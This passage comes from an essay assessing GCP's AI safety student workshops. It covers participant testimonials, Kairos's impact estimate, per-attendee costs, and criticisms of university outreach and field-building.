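Bergal could not share the survey's written answers, so the post includes accounts from nine people whose work Bergal considers valuable. None of them mentions GCP, but four describe other short workshops held in 2022:

- Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, went to Impact Generator, a small workshop series on global catastrophic risks in the San Francisco Bay Area. A conversation there led to a teaching job at an AI safety bootcamp, and a planned three-day trip lasted six weeks. Nadeau called the workshop "a major acceleration".
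- Rachel Weinberg met someone at Impact Generator who later took on a futurism conference at the last minute. Weinberg helped to run it, and went on to start a conference about AI.
- Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI, left a workshop called Icecone convinced that AI safety mattered. Floyd found the amount spent on each attendee "kind of absurd", but took it as a sign that the organizers really thought the attendees should work on the problem.
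- Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, flew in from Australia for Icecone and met leading researchers and funders. Kidd ranked it third among the influences on his career, after a university group and a book.

These accounts make it plausible that a few days can greatly affect a career. But Bergal chose the accounts partly because the people had done well, and most of the four were already involved in some way. Nadeau had worried about AI since high school, and Kidd had already run an EA group and taken an AI safety course. In such cases, a workshop may lead someone to start a career some months earlier rather than to choose it in the first place, which is still useful but much less valuable.

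Bergal lists GCP's workshops among the events that tend to work, and would like to see more retreats where promising students can meet AI safety professionals. Bergal speculates from anecdotes that in-person events get people to seriously consider a career change they had only thought about in the abstract. Events can apparently have a sizable effect even when they aren't exceptionally good, whereas most books, blogs and videos reach few people. Bergal has access to far more data than the public does, but this judgment comes from the team that funded GCP, in a post meant to persuade people to take up field-building.

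### Kairos's assessment

Kairos, founded in mid-2024, took over when GCP's leaders left for other opportunities. In the announcement, Topaz wrote that the data Kairos had seen pointed to a strong record of motivating highly talented people and giving them the knowledge to get started. Kairos thought the workshops were especially useful as a way in for generalists and people without technical skills. It believed their impact on participants was "within an order of magnitude" of SPAR's, its similarly priced research program.

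An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the workshops could have anywhere from a tenth of SPAR's impact to ten times as much. If SPAR changed the career of one participant in 20, a GCP workshop would change the career of between one attendee in 200 and one in two. At an estimated $2,450 per attendee for a 30-person workshop in 2024, each changed career would cost between $4,900 and $490,000, and at the higher figure Open Philanthropy's whole November 2024 grant would have paid for one.

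Kairos seems to be conceding that the workshops have less impact than SPAR, though not drastically less. It probably didn't mean that every value in the range was equally likely. But the announcement includes neither the data nor a definition of impact, so readers can't narrow the range themselves.

Kairos was also introducing its own new program and advertising for someone to run it, so it had reason to be positive. But taking on the workshops was a significant commitment for an organization that still had only three staff in January 2026, and it probably wouldn't have done so if the data had looked bad.

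This judgment is also not fully independent of the funder's. Open Philanthropy had made Kairos responsible for funding most university AI safety groups, saying it had a strong team and a substantive record of supporting organizers. The two organizations may simply share a view of what works.

### The workshops in 2026

The first workshop under Kairos with a known place and month was in Oxford in June 2026, so the pause may have lasted longer than planned. It is unclear who paid for that workshop or for the others Kairos planned for that year. Kairos announced in 2026 that it had raised $50 million and was hiring for ten roles, some of them in events, but the workshops' share isn't known.

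GCP is a slightly strange fit for Kairos. While it was small, Kairos concentrated on programs where each extra participant costs little. Each extra student at a residential workshop costs much more, because they need a bed and often a flight. Kairos expects its programs to send participants to each other, which could justify the expense. Sharing participants would also make the workshops harder to evaluate, since a student who attends one and then joins SPAR could count as a success for both.

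### Objections to student outreach

The main criticism specific to GCP is that outsiders can't check its results. The objections below are about student groups or field-building in general, and apply to the workshops to different degrees.

In 2022, Zabel of Open Philanthropy feared that generous pay would attract organizers who did not share the funder's goals. Motives mattered because the work the funder was paying for is hard to measure, and someone motivated by money might leave for a better offer or start using the group for another purpose. But the team had also heard of many promising people put off by low pay, and Zabel hoped that a larger staff would catch most applicants who were only pretending to care.

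GCP didn't pay its attendees, but a nearly free trip to Berkeley or Oxford could attract people for the wrong reasons too. Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, recalled that student retreat participants used to help cover the cost, and wanted more groups to ask for this again. McCurdy thought contributing gave people a stake in the event, but admitted there wasn't much evidence for this. GCP's $35 charge fits that reasoning, though it covered very little of the cost, which was more than $2,000 per person.

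Zabel was less troubled by how the spending looked, and thought that explaining it had worked fairly well so far, especially with the people whose opinions mattered most to the team's goals. The team later ended undergraduate stipends, which suggests that explaining the spending worked less well with other students.

Weak organizers were a further concern, because they could misrepresent important ideas and put good people off. Bergal thought the team might learn that a bad first impression does little lasting harm, and that it should have funded more organizers. It might instead learn that its standards had been too low, and had driven away the most promising people and damaged trust within the community. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* also warns that university groups easily fall apart without strong organizers. GCP was less exposed to this risk because one central team ran all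 its workshops.

### Reasoning and retreats

In 2023 a critic named Dave argued on the EA Forum that student groups had problems with how they reason and recruit. McCurdy replied that CEA was also quite worried about standards of reasoning. One of the most common reasons it declined to support a group was that the organizers agreed with EA ideas without understanding the main arguments for and against them. CEA tested for this by raising counterarguments in interviews, though McCurdy acknowledged that some people got through who shouldn't have.

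The part about retreats is the most relevant to GCP. McCurdy thought retreats give people time to think about big questions and show them others who have acted on the answers. McCurdy rejected the view that retreats work mainly by disabling people's "epistemic immune systems", meaning the skepticism that normally protects them from bad arguments. McCurdy agreed that the results vary a lot, and strongly favored participants having other communities to go back to. McCurdy often felt out of place at the first few retreats, which were very intense, but did not regret going.

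This defense is close to Bergal's explanation of why events work, and it doesn't fully answer the criticism. Spending three days with impressive people who have changed their careers could make a bad argument as persuasive as a good one. Even a reliable count of career changes would not show whether good or bad arguments had persuaded the students. GCP's advance reading and its openness to undecided students should have helped, but it is unclear how much time GCP gave to skeptics.

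Others objected to the focus on elite universities. *University groups*, an index of EA Forum posts, lists an August 2022 post on whether EA should shift away from such universities a bit. McCurdy expected most people with extremely impactful careers to come from other universities, but still thought CEA should often put its limited resources into the top ones, where future influence is most concentrated. GCP took applicants from anywhere, though not all could get help with travel.

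### Could field-building make things worse?

Some readers of Bergal's 2026 post on LessWrong had a more basic worry, that field-building also supplies people to the companies making AI more powerful. One commenter suggested that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, products of recruitment around existential risk. The commenter argued that the whole effort has probably done more harm than good so far if those companies are counted among its results.

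One reply was that anyone who blames field-building for the companies must also credit it for the movement that takes the risks seriously. The reply added that without either, the world might have faced the same dangers slightly later and less prepared. Replies about current programs relied more on where participants end up. A commenter from MATS reported that eight of its alumni work in safety for every one who works on making AI more capable. There is no comparable figure for GCP, and the MATS ratio is a poor substitute because MATS trains researchers, while GCP introduced students to the field.

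Another commenter guessed that half of the people who start in AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research, and would already give less priority to the early stages of recruitment. This objection is more serious for an introductory workshop than for a program that trains people who are nearly ready to work. Others answered that most of the field's impact doesn't come from research, and that the objection is much weaker for policy and communications. If they are right, the workshops' most promising participants may be generalists and non-technical students, the groups Kairos thinks the workshops help most.
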